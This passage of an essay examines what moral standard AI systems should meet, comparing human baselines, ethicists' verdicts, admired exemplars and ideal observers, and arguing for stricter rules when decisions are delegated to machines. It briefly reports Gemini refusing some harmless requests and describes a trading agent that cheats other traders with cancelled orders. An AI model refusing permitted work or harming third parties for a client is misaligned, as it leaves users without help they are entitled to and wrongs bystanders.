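The right baseline depends on its purpose. If the firm wants to predict what will happen when the assistant replaces the whole staff, the baseline should include the drunk advisers, because clients do meet them. The replacement would cut the number of misled clients from 49 to 40 in every thousand. If the firm wants to know how good the assistant has to be, it makes little sense to include the drunk advisers, because the assistant would get credit for beating conduct that the firm already forbids. The firm could also send those ten advisers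 home and cut the number of misled clients to 10 in every thousand without any assistant.

As in Koopman's pedestrian example, the average also doesn't show who is worse off. If the advisers have equal numbers of clients, the risk would rise from 1% to 4% for nine clients in ten, so the argument from substitution fails for them.

In an odder example, *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) takes its human baseline for a healthcare robot from 422 pupils, aged about ten, at three primary schools in Seoul. The children read a story about Aimer, a robot that lives with a boy called Minho. Minho has cavities and asks for candy, and Aimer brings it. His family disapproves, so the next day Aimer refuses. Minho then tells Aimer to take candy secretly from Mina, who lives next door, and Aimer refuses again. The children said what they would have done in Aimer's place and why. The study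 proposes that a future healthcare robot would pass the moral Turing test if its answers resembled the children's.

The study was limited to a ten-year-old's morality to reach a more definite result, which may be a sensible way to place a robot on a scale of moral development. But that standard would be far too low for healthcare, since no hospital would put a ten-year-old in charge of a patient's medicines, however well the child reasoned about stealing candy.

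A baseline of only competent adults would still include the wrongs that a whole society accepts. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, American lenders commonly asked a married woman for her husband's signature. A lending machine that did the same in 1970 would have matched conscientious, sober and well-trained loan officers. Comparing it with them would not have exposed the fault, and many judges of the time would have missed it too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising work on Turing's test and machine ethics, notes that ethics must be more than copying what the majority does. Requiring the machine to commit half as many wrongs as the loan officers wouldn't have helped either, because a regulator would have counted only what people then recognised as wrongs.

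### When moral theories disagree

Defenders of comparison can reply that any other measure needs a moral theory, and moral theories conflict. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) suggests that if every human had a say in what a moral machine should be like, no machine would qualify, because people's views are so incompatible. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, argue that attempts to benchmark the ethics of AI systems fail and will keep failing, though they want other kinds of evaluation instead. A comparison appears to avoid the problem, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can often agree about which of two advisers behaved worse, even if they may never agree on a theory.

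Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen also defend judging machines by what they do. *Moral Machines Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, Philosophy Now's review of their book, quotes their claim that "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter" for the practical work of designing such agents. One reason for this view, according to Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, is that we have access only to performance, in people and in robots. We call a woman generous, for example, because we see her act generously.

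This is less true of robots than of people. Nobody can make a human adviser repeat a conversation a hundred times with no memory of the earlier ones, but Libert and colleagues did the equivalent with nine language models. Engineers can also change one detail and run the case again, or compare the assistant with last month's version. They can learn far more about a machine's behaviour this way than from a side-by-side comparison with a person. Wallach and Allen's claim also concerns what kind of evidence matters, setting aside consciousness and free will. It doesn't imply that human behaviour is good enough, and according to the review, they suggest that machines might exceed people morally.

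Bohn defends the moral Turing test as a sufficiency test, meaning that passing is good enough evidence that an artificial intelligence acts morally, but failing proves nothing. This answers the objection that a machine could fail by behaving too well, but not the objection that a machine could pass because people behave badly. The second objection is about what a pass is sufficient for, and Bohn's question is whether an artificial intelligence can act morally at all. An adviser who misleads 20 clients in 100 can act morally, but her clients would still prefer another adviser. Bohn may therefore be right about his own question without giving a regulator a reason to accept a pass as enough.

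A different defence treats comparison as a matter of fairness. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) argues that Turing's test, which most readers take as a benchmark, can also be read as a demand for fair play. If we count a person who can hold a conversation as intelligent, we should count a machine that does the same. Hostile interrogation would then be an unfair test, because an intelligent human wouldn't hold up well under it either. This is a good rule for deciding whether to call a machine intelligent, but a poor one for deciding whether to let it advise clients, because some of them will be hostile and will try to trick it. The machine loses nothing if we test it harder than we test a human adviser, and its clients may gain a lot.

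Moral disagreement is also a weaker reason for comparing agents with people than it seems. Judges still use their own moral views to decide which of two agents is worse, so the comparison depends on unstated moral views. And moral theories that conflict over difficult dilemmas agree about many ordinary cases. Under almost any of them, it is wrong to tell a 58-year-old that her savings will last when they will run out when she is 76. A regulator can list that as a serious wrong and limit how often it happens without finding out how often human advisers do it.

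## The case for moral exemplars and ideal judges

A regulator who wants a list of the serious wrongs a machine must avoid would naturally ask people who are unusually good at ethics to write it. Supporters of the exemplar standard go further and want machines to match the best human judgement or conduct in everything they do. They disagree about whether to look for it in the verdicts that professional ethicists share, the lives of people we admire, or the judgement of an imaginary, impartial judge who knows every fact.

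### Turning ethicists' verdicts into principles

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on machine ethics since the field's early years. They think most people are far from ideal ethical agents, partly because they tend to favour themselves, so an engineer who copies ordinary people will copy their faults. "We are not ideal beings!" Susan Anderson says in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview about their work.

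The Andersons would change the comparative moral Turing test to compare the machine's choice with what a trained ethicist recommends in the same dilemma. This replaces the typical person with an expert, but it also replaces people's actual behavior with advice about what one ought to do.

One of the Andersons' early projects concerns a patient who refuses a recommended treatment. A health-care worker, who has duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that duties like these always count but that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes precedence, so the Andersons had a program learn one from examples.

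They scored how far each choice satisfied or violated each duty, from +2 to −2, which gave 18 possible cases. After seeing the right answers to four of them, the program found a rule that also gave the right answers to the other 14. The worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or lose the patient a great deal of good. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this rule before. They then used it in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell a doctor that a patient has refused. (The "right answers" came from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree with them.)

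Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other kinds of dilemma, such as whether a car should take control from its driver. It works like this:

1. An ethicist describes a case, says which of two actions is better, and scores both actions on each duty.
2. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.
3. It starts with a rule that prefers every action to every other, and raises the minimum difference it requires on each duty until the rule no longer endorses a wrong action.
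4. If this makes the rule miss a right action, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

Suppose a driver swerves round an object into a clear lane. The ethicist says that the car should leave her alone. In a second case, the driver drifts in and out of her lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says that the car should take control. The differences in scores are:

| Case | Better action | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
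|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving round an object | Leave her alone | 0 | +2 |
| Drifting between lanes | Take control | +2 | −2 |

From these two cases, the program learns to prefer an action if it is at least one point better at keeping the car in its lane, or if it is at most one point worse on each of the two duties.

After six cases the rule has five clauses, and it still has a serious fault. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane. Under another, an action is preferable if it is better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose the driver is steering out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car could take over and stay in the lane. Taking over is preferable under the first clause and leaving her in control is preferable under the second, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover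 everything and that more would refine the rule. Adding a case with a child in the road would presumably fix this fault, but someone has to think of that case before the car encounters it.

Anderson and Anderson tested their principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and at least three of the five agreed with it on every question.

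This result is less impressive than it sounds. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the figure falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from. The result is some evidence that ethicists agree about fairly routine cases, but it provides much less evidence about how the principles would work in new ones. Researchers have since used an ethicist as a standard for judging language models too.

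Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They also expect more agreement about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. This is a sensible limit on what to automate, but a machine can't always avoid deciding. If ethicists are divided over whether to tell a client in a hospital waiting room that her savings will run out, an assistant that keeps quiet has still made a choice. It can avoid choosing only if a human adviser is available to take over.

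### How ethicists behave

The philosopher Eric Dietrich took the same idea further. He argued that evolution has disposed humans to behave immorally, and that we could build machines with our good qualities but without this disposition. These machines, which he called "humans 2.0", would follow principles from ethicists, whom he considered exceptions to the general immorality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) report in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that he even proposed that humans "exit the stage" and leave the planet to the machines. Even if he was right about how badly humans behave, it doesn't follow that machines should replace them. Humans can build better-behaved machines and live alongside them, as when a firm builds an honest retirement assistant to serve its clients.

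Researchers can check whether ethicists really are an exception. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters:

- membership of academic societies
- voting
- keeping in touch with one's mother
- eating meat
- donating blood and organs
- answering students' emails
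- giving to charity
- answering questionnaires honestly

For some of these, they could also measure behaviour directly and compare it with what the professors reported.

The ethicists held stricter views on some issues, including meat and charity, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. For example, 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating such meat at their previous evening meal.

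These results are a problem for Dietrich and for any firm that would choose ethicists as its exemplars. They are less of a problem for the Andersons, who use ethicists' verdicts as a guide but not their conduct. A professor may eat beef out of appetite even though she thinks it is wrong, but a machine that adopts her verdict has no such appetite.

Still, even the experts may not meet a standard built from their verdicts, and they might revise some of those verdicts if they had to live by them. The ethicists surveyed also agreed little about some ordinary questions. Only 60% took the same side on beef, so a catering robot that followed the Andersons' advice would have no principle about it. Most of the eight issues are not closely related to the work a machine would do, so the study doesn't show whether ethicists would be more honest than other people with a client whose savings are running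 out.

### Learning from admired people

Many moral theories start with a concept, such as happiness or reason, and use it to work out who is good. *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) starts with good people. Zagzebski models it on a theory of how words like "gold" get their meaning. People talked about gold for thousands of years without knowing its atomic structure, because they could point to a piece and mean "stuff like that". Zagzebski argues that we can point to Confucius or Francis of Assisi in the same way, and mean "persons like that", before we know what makes them good. We pick them out by admiration and then learn about their goodness from stories and psychological research.

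She defines other moral concepts by reference to these people:

- A *virtue* is a trait we admire in an admirable person.
- A *right act* is what an admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favour in the circumstances.
- A *duty* is an act that an admirable person would feel guilty about not doing.

To apply this to the retirement assistant, a firm would find the advisers people admire most, study how they give bad news, and train the assistant to do the same. The firm wouldn't need to define good timing first, which is an advantage over a list of duties because tact is hard to write down. Some developers already tell their models to act as an exemplary professional would.

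People may admire the wrong adviser, such as one who always tells clients that things will work out. Zagzebski thinks that admiration is generally trustworthy if it survives reflection and other people's criticism, but she accepts that a whole community could be radically wrong about its exemplars. For example, American lenders in 1970 might have admired a colleague who always got the husband's signature before lending to a married woman.

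Virtue ethics has been much less popular with engineers than theories based on rules or consequences, but *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) turns part of Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. In the model, a learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased by the action and believes that its total effects are good. An agent whose actions the learner admires often enough becomes an exemplar. The learner then looks for a trait, meaning a type of action that the exemplar repeats in similar situations, and adopts it. If the exemplar is honest with both Jack and Jill, the learner infers that it should be honest with everyone.

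They tried this in a simulated marketplace. A seller had one new item and one old one, and described both accurately. A second agent watched the seller, learned a simple form of honesty, and answered accurately when asked about another old item.

The simulation shows that a program can copy a trait from very few examples, but not that it can find someone worth copying, because the researchers told the second agent that the seller was an exemplar. The formal definition of a virtuous person helps little, since it requires only that a certain number of agents regard the person as an exemplar, and a popular fraudster could qualify. An assistant that learned honesty as a rule for every conversation would also blurt out bad news in a hospital waiting room. Govindarajulu and colleagues call their notion of learning quite abstract and say that more complex traits may need more sophisticated methods.

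Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, objects that the model is closer to consequentialism, the view that an act's effects determine whether it is right, than to virtue ethics. The agents admire actions for their good effects, so the model starts with a theory of value and uses it to identify the admirable person, whereas Zagzebski starts with the admirable person. Stenseke also points out that people may disagree severely about who is an exemplar. He suggests giving the machine a moral goal and letting it learn whatever traits help achieve it. But somebody has to choose the goal, which is at least as hard as choosing the exemplar.

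### Saints and human weaknesses

The computer scientist James Gips thought in 1994 that robots might succeed morally where people fail. In a passage that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, he wrote that few people "live their lives flawlessly as moral saints" but that a robot could.

In her 1982 essay "Moral Saints", the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that moral perfection is not an especially reasonable or desirable ideal for a person. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. A saint who spends every spare hour helping others has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. Wolf concludes that a person can be wonderful without being perfectly moral.

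Much of this loss falls on the saint, and a machine with no life of its own wouldn't suffer it. The retirement assistant gives up nothing by never learning the oboe. But Wolf also expects saints to be rather dull and humourless company, and this worry does apply to machines. An assistant that expected saintliness from its clients might respond to a woman's plans for a cruise by suggesting she give the money to famine relief. The firm would do better to make the assistant strict about its own honesty but relaxed about how she spends her retirement.

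Grigoletto (2018) argues that ordinary people face a related problem when they try to emulate saints and heroes. He distinguishes strict emulation from following an exemplar by inference. I think inference is also the better option for machines, because much of what we admire in people is a response to human weakness. Philippa Foot argued that virtues are corrective, each helping us where we are tempted or lack motivation. Courage, for example, helps us act despite fear, and self-restraint helps us resist temptation. These virtues have nothing to correct in a machine if it feels no fear and, as Moor and DeBaets suggested, has no temptations.

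A machine might need different virtues from ours. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* describes a hypothetical strong AI whose virtues would be very unlike ours because its body, needs and experience of time would be very different. Stenseke argues that virtues should help an agent do its particular job well, so a companion robot for elderly people needs different virtues from a self-driving car. Zagzebski allows for something similar among people, since an exemplar may have reasons for acting that don't apply to an ordinary person, and vice versa.

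Copying even an excellent person can also set too low a standard. Arnold and Scheutz's pharmacy robot should copy the best pharmacist in the country's concern that nobody takes the wrong medicine, but not her limits. The exemplar then provides the machine's aim, and its engineers still have to work out how well the machine can achieve it.

### An ideal judge with the user's values

An imaginary judge needn't have human weaknesses at all. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say how an "ideal observer" would react to it. His observer meets six conditions:

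- It is *omniscient* about facts other than ethical ones.
- It is *omnipercipient*, which means that it can picture and use all of those facts at the same time.
- It is *disinterested*, so it doesn't favour any particular person or thing.
- It is *dispassionate*, so emotions don't sway it.
- It is *consistent*, so it always reacts to the same kind of act in the same way.
- It is *normal* in other respects, like an average human being.

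Firth left ethical facts out of the first condition to avoid circularity. If the observer had to know what was right, he couldn't use its reactions to explain what "right" means.

No human being could be such an observer, but in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue that software could come closer. They start with ordinary failures to live by one's own principles, as when you want to recycle a cup but don't know what it is made of or where the bin's contents will go. Their proposed advisor would ask about your values, gather the relevant facts and rank your options by how well each fits those values. You would then decide whether to take its advice.

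Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor can't use every fact, and it is disinterested only until someone instructs it otherwise. It selects the facts that matter according to the user's values, so its judgements are conditional, such as "if you care about animal suffering, you ought to eat at this restaurant." It is close to an ideal judge of facts, but it leaves the choice of values to the user and so can't judge whether those values are good enough.

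Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that a psychopath could use the advisor as easily as a saint could. They propose that moral experts install basic filters, such as ones that stop it from recommending killing or stealing, while leaving users free to be utilitarians or Catholics within those limits. They also hope that the advisor would improve its users' values by giving advice that surprises them. It might tell a committed utilitarian to give half her income to charity, and she might then decide to give a third instead or reconsider utilitarianism.

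These safeguards are less convincing when the user and the person affected are different people. If the retirement firm supplies the values, it could tell the assistant to favour the firm's own funds without asking it to kill or steal. The client would get advice from a well-informed and consistent judge working for the firm. A standard for such an assistant has to specify whose interests the assistant serves. Firth's requirement that it favour nobody in particular protects the client better than the advisor's adjustable version does.

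Critics of Firth also object that his ideal judge lacks emotions, which they think are essential to morality. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions matter for what they do, such as alerting us to a possible wrong, and that the advisor could do the same with less bias. It could also tell a user when compassion or anger would be appropriate. This is plausible for a choice between two brands of eggs, but it is less clear that software can notice that a client is frightened. Perhaps it could learn to do so without being frightened itself.

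A compromise is to start with human judgements and try to remove their faults. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a method for deciding who should receive a donated kidney that combines top-down principles with bottom-up learning and aims to correct errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. Correcting for ignorance is relatively uncontroversial, but removing bias requires first deciding which preferences are biases, and people who disagree about whether younger patients should come first will also disagree about whether that preference is a bias.

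### Whether machines would reason better

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that any of this would make machines better moral reasoners than people. (They use "artificial moral agent" more narrowly than usual, for machines that do their own moral reasoning.) They argue that a machine can be better only by some standard of moral truth, and that every philosophical account of moral knowledge faces serious objections. If a machine did discover a new moral truth, we would have to accept its superiority on faith. They add that good moral judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand their moral reasoning to machines could lose the skill. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

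Machine ethicists have published at least two replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Adam Poulsen, both Andersons and five co-authors wrote *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They don't all accept the reasons that van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticise, but they agree that research on artificial moral agents is valuable. In *Making moral machines* (2020), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argue for continuing to develop these agents responsibly. They want people to ask which machines are appropriate for which purposes and settings, rather than whether moral machines are a good idea in general.

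There is less reason to demand a theory of moral truth when we ask about particular settings. Conflicting theories agree, for example, that an assistant shouldn't mislead clients about their savings. The demand is much more reasonable when a machine claims to have found a moral truth nobody recognises.

Whether people lose skill depends on how they use the machine. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor leaves the decision to the user and might make her think harder, but a busy user could accept the top option every time. Neither they nor van Wynsberghe and Robbins measure which is more likely.

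Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are more convincing about consistency, which supporters often list among a machine's moral advantages. Consistency is valuable only if the machine has the right answer. If an admired adviser wrongly believes that frightened clients are better off not knowing, she misleads only her own clients. An AI assistant that learns this belief from her and applies it consistently will mislead every frightened client the firm has.

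## The case for demanding more when decisions are delegated to machines

People commonly give six reasons for asking more of a machine than of a person. One is the danger that a single mistaken belief will reach every client. Some of the reasons support stricter rules, some support a lower failure rate, and some support limits on where anyone may use the machine.

All six matter most when nobody checks the machine's decisions. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, point out that people can usually intervene before a machine-learning system does harm, which makes up for its poor moral judgement. Nobody does this for an agent that acts without supervision. If the retirement assistant only drafted replies for an adviser to send, she could hold back the reply to the client in the hospital waiting room.

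### Excuses that machines lack

An adviser who gives a client a misleading answer at the end of a twelve-hour day has done something wrong, but her manager will probably blame her less than if she had been fresh. Her tiredness softens the judgement without changing the rule against misleading clients. We tolerate some human failures only because people get tired, frightened or tempted. Machines lack these excuses, which is a reason to demand a lower failure rate from them but not to give them new rules.

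In principle, we can use this argument to calculate how much more to demand of a machine. Suppose, for illustration, that human advisers mislead 20 clients in 100, and a study finds that exhaustion or the lure of a commission explains 12 of those cases. An assistant that suffers from neither should then mislead no more than eight in 100.

*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites the same human weaknesses for a more modest purpose, to defend Arkin's hope of building a robot that behaves better than the average soldier. Concluding that a machine must do better, and not only that it could, also requires the premise behind the pharmacy robot example, that an agent should avoid wrongs it can easily avoid.

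Machines also have weaknesses. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, and the man in the car died. A calculation that subtracts the 12 excusable human failures should therefore also add any machine failures that no alert person would commit. If engineers could not have prevented these, they too have an excuse, but the company could still have kept the machine out of situations it handled badly.

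### Decisions made in advance

A driver startled by a small animal might swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family. Prosecutors would probably not charge her, because she had only an instant to react and meant no harm. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that the people who program and build a driverless car lack "the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". They are under no urgent time pressure when they decide how the car will react, so they owe better decisions than a surprised driver makes.

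When an animal appears in front of a self-driving car, the right response depends on the animal's size, whether a truck is close behind, what lies on either side of the road and how many people are in the car. The car often can't leave the decision to its passenger. Lin cites simulations in which people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to understand the situation, while a typical accident allows one or two.

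Time to reflect can also change which rule is right. In another of Lin's examples, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A driver who swerves towards the rider with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive, may have made a reasonable choice. A manufacturer that programs every car to do so punishes riders for wearing helmets, and some may stop wearing them. An acceptable choice for one driver can therefore be a bad policy for a million cars, which supports stricter rules for machines, or at least different ones.

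However, designers know less in advance than the argument may suggest. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one and knows exactly what will happen. Nyholm points out that car designers must choose without knowing which situations will arise or how much harm each response will do. He also reports that Johannes Himmelreich doubts a car going too fast to avoid a crash could make a meaningful choice in the time left.

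Designers have even less control over a language model, because nobody at the firm wrote the sentence that misled the client. But they could foresee that frightened clients would ask about their savings, and they had months to test such conversations. It is reasonable to hold them to a higher standard for the kinds of situation they could foresee, even if they could not predict each reply.

### A thousand clerks and one system

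Suppose a benefits office has to decide 1,000 claims. It could give one claim to each of 1,000 clerks, who each have an independent 1% chance of making an error. Or it could give all the claims to one system, which has a 1% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong and otherwise makes no mistakes. Either way, each claimant faces a 1% risk of a wrong decision, and the average number of errors is 10.

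The two options differ in their standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average. For the clerks, it is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so they will usually make between 4 and 16 errors. Fewer than one in ten million batches of claims would have more than 30 errors. For the system, the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99. On average, it makes no errors in 99 out of 100 batches and 1,000 errors in the remaining one.

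Most real systems fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always occur together, the standard deviation is √(9.9 × (1 + 999ρ)).

| Correlation between errors | Average errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clerks) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (the system) | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread.

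The spread of errors matters because offices can usually correct only so many at once, so an error can do more harm when many others occur with it. Suppose the appeals staff can correct 30 wrong decisions before the claimants' rent is due. They could correct practically all the clerks' errors, but if the system failed, they would correct 30 and leave 970 families without their rent. Both the system and the clerks make an average of 10 errors per batch, but an average of 9.7 of the system's errors remain uncorrected, compared with almost none of the clerks'.

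If engineers cut the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of uncorrected errors would fall to about one. But the office could do better by releasing decisions 30 at a time and checking a few before releasing more. A fault that made every decision wrong would then affect at most 30 families, and the staff could help them all. A subtler fault would take more checking to find. The argument from correlated error therefore mainly supports limits on use, such as releasing decisions in stages, keeping some clerks, or dividing the claims between two systems with different designs.

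Correlated errors can also deny people a second chance. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse only one reliable borrower in 1,000. If the banks use the same system, all three will refuse one in ten.

The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same group. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than other defendants, though its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms. The Atlantic's *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* raises the possibility of "mega-accidents" if hackers attack networked cars, and compares them to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

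People make correlated errors too. A thousand clerks who learn the rules from the same mistaken manual will all make the same mistake, much as American lenders once all asked for the husband's signature. A fair comparison with machines would measure how often clerks err together instead of assuming they never do.

### Risks that people never agreed to

Unlike a client choosing a financial adviser, a pedestrian can't choose which cars share her street. To show why this might matter, Simpson and Müller imagine a world based on *The Wind in the Willows* in which only toads have cars. Rats, moles and badgers are always pedestrians, so they face a new danger that they never accepted and don't benefit from. It seems the toads should never be allowed to hit anyone. By the same reasoning, a robot weapon should never kill a civilian by mistake.

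Simpson and Müller reject that conclusion, because civilians in a war already face danger from human soldiers. They build on an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying and a government can choose how to reduce it:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
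| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk causes fewer deaths than halving it for everyone, but it puts a million people in five times as much danger as before for the sake of the rest. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but everyone is safer than they were. Simpson and Müller argue that robot weapons could work this second way, since one side's soldiers would escape the danger of combat and the other side's civilians would be safer than if they faced human troops.

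They conclude that such a weapon must meet two conditions. It must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. The second condition makes this standard stricter than the ordinary-human one. It would require the retirement firm to do the afternoon's work that cuts the number of misled clients from 20 to five. Taken literally, it could also keep engineers working forever, since another month might always bring a small improvement, and people can die because of the delay. A sensible version would require every improvement whose benefit justifies the work and delay it requires.

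Who introduces a new risk matters more than whether pedestrians consented to it, since they never consented to human drivers either. Lin suggests that someone who puts a driverless car on the road may have to absorb most of the harm when the alternative is hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. This would be stricter than the rule we usually apply to human drivers, whom we readily forgive for saving themselves. According to Nyholm, a Mercedes representative described the opposite policy in 2016, saying that the company's cars would always prioritise their owners.

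When the people at risk are clients, the firm can ask for their consent. But their consent means little if a client who refuses the assistant gets no advice, so the firm would also have to offer her a human adviser.

### When nobody can answer for the harm

Simpson and Müller also discuss a 2007 argument by Sparrow. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow argues that we can't fairly blame the designers, because the system learns and they could not predict what it would do. We can't fairly blame the commander either, because she is no more responsible than she would be for a soldier who disobeyed her. Blaming the machine is pointless because it can't suffer punishment. If war is permissible only when someone is responsible for each killing, then nobody may use the weapon.

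Simpson and Müller reply that partial competence in a machine doesn't excuse the people who rely on it. Someone who lets a learner driver drive alone is negligent, and so is a commander who arms children. But they accept that some harm may be nobody's fault. Suppose regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, and the drug stays within that limit. The company may owe an affected patient compensation, but it hasn't done anything blameworthy.

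The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a machine cannot answer for the harm it causes. In Barrow's (2022) summary of her view in *Moral Zombies*, an algorithm feels neither pleasure nor pain, so it can't understand the claims of the people it hurts. But The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful future military robot would need to interpret and respond to human blame, which could make blaming it worthwhile.

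Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, thinks that this worry misses the purpose of accountability, which is better behaviour. Like Moor, he would therefore repair a faulty machine instead of punishing it. Repair helps the next client, but the one who has already retired on false advice needs an explanation and compensation. Companies do not reliably provide either. Nyholm notes that Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus, while Tesla denied all responsibility for the crash with the white truck.

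A lower failure rate would reduce the number of people left without an answer, but would not help those still left without one. The argument better supports a rule that nobody should deploy the machine until some person or company has agreed to explain its failures and pay for them. That person or company also needs real control over the machine. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

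### Acting for someone else

A trustee, who manages property on another person's behalf, generally may not use her position to make a profit without permission, even if the owner loses nothing. A stranger who sells the owner shares has no such duty. The trustee is therefore held to stricter rules, rather than only being expected to follow the same rules more reliably.

These duties come from the role, whoever fills it. Susienka makes a similar point about doctors, who owe care to their own patients, and judges, who owe justice and respect to the defendants in their courtrooms. A firm that gives a trustee's work to a machine should therefore expect it to follow a trustee's rules. The conduct of typical trustees shouldn't be the standard, because a duty doesn't get weaker when many people neglect it. But this argument doesn't support asking more of the machine than of a human trustee.

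It can be harder to say whom a machine acts for. A lawyer would normally refuse to represent both a landlord and a tenant in the same dispute, but one AI assistant could advise both in separate conversations. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that artificial agents might one day allocate hospital beds and ventilators. Such a system would have to be fair to all patients and could not be loyal to one of them, as her own doctor can be. According to The Atlantic, a privately owned car might likewise owe its owner a loyalty that a city bus doesn't owe its passengers.

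The trustee argument adds duties towards the client without removing any ordinary duties, so loyalty to the client doesn't permit wronging other people. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe a trading agent that places large orders, lets them move the price, and cancels them before anyone can accept. This might make money for the client, but it cheats the other traders.

### Faults that engineers can find and fix

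Defenders of machines reply that engineers can correct a shared fault everywhere at once. The journalist John Naughton takes up this idea in a newspaper column, *Biased machines may be easier to fix than biased humans*. If a thousand clerks share a prejudice, their employer has to change a thousand minds. After the crash with the bus, by contrast, Google promised a software update to make its cars better at predicting what buses would do.

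A bad correction spreads as fast as the error it was meant to fix. Google gave its Gemini image generator hidden instructions to show a range of people, because earlier image generators had produced offensive stereotypes. Susienka recounts that in February 2024, Gemini responded to a request for German soldiers in 1943 with a racially diverse group. It also refused some harmless requests. A company should therefore release its corrections in stages too.

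Somebody also has to notice the fault first. The soldiers were easy to spot, but a wrongly refused benefit claim looks much like a correct refusal. If the benefits office took ten batches to notice the failure, it would already have made 10,000 wrong decisions.

Masley also argues that companies can watch machines far more closely than they could decently watch employees. A firm can record everything its assistant writes and replay any conversation that went wrong. This weakens the case for demanding near-perfection before release, because the firm can catch some faults early, but it also lets us demand more of the firm. A bank may have an excuse for missing a loan officer's hidden prejudice, since it can't read her mind, but it has much less excuse if it stores every decision its system makes and never looks for a pattern.

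Inspectors may need to test a machine more rigorously than a person, even when they require the same conduct from both. The Atlantic considers the complaint that it would be unfair to give a driverless car a tougher test than a teenager gets. A 40-minute driving test is enough for the teenager partly because we presume she can use her judgement in situations the test leaves out. We know too little about a new kind of car to presume the same, so passing that test is weaker evidence that the car can handle those situations.

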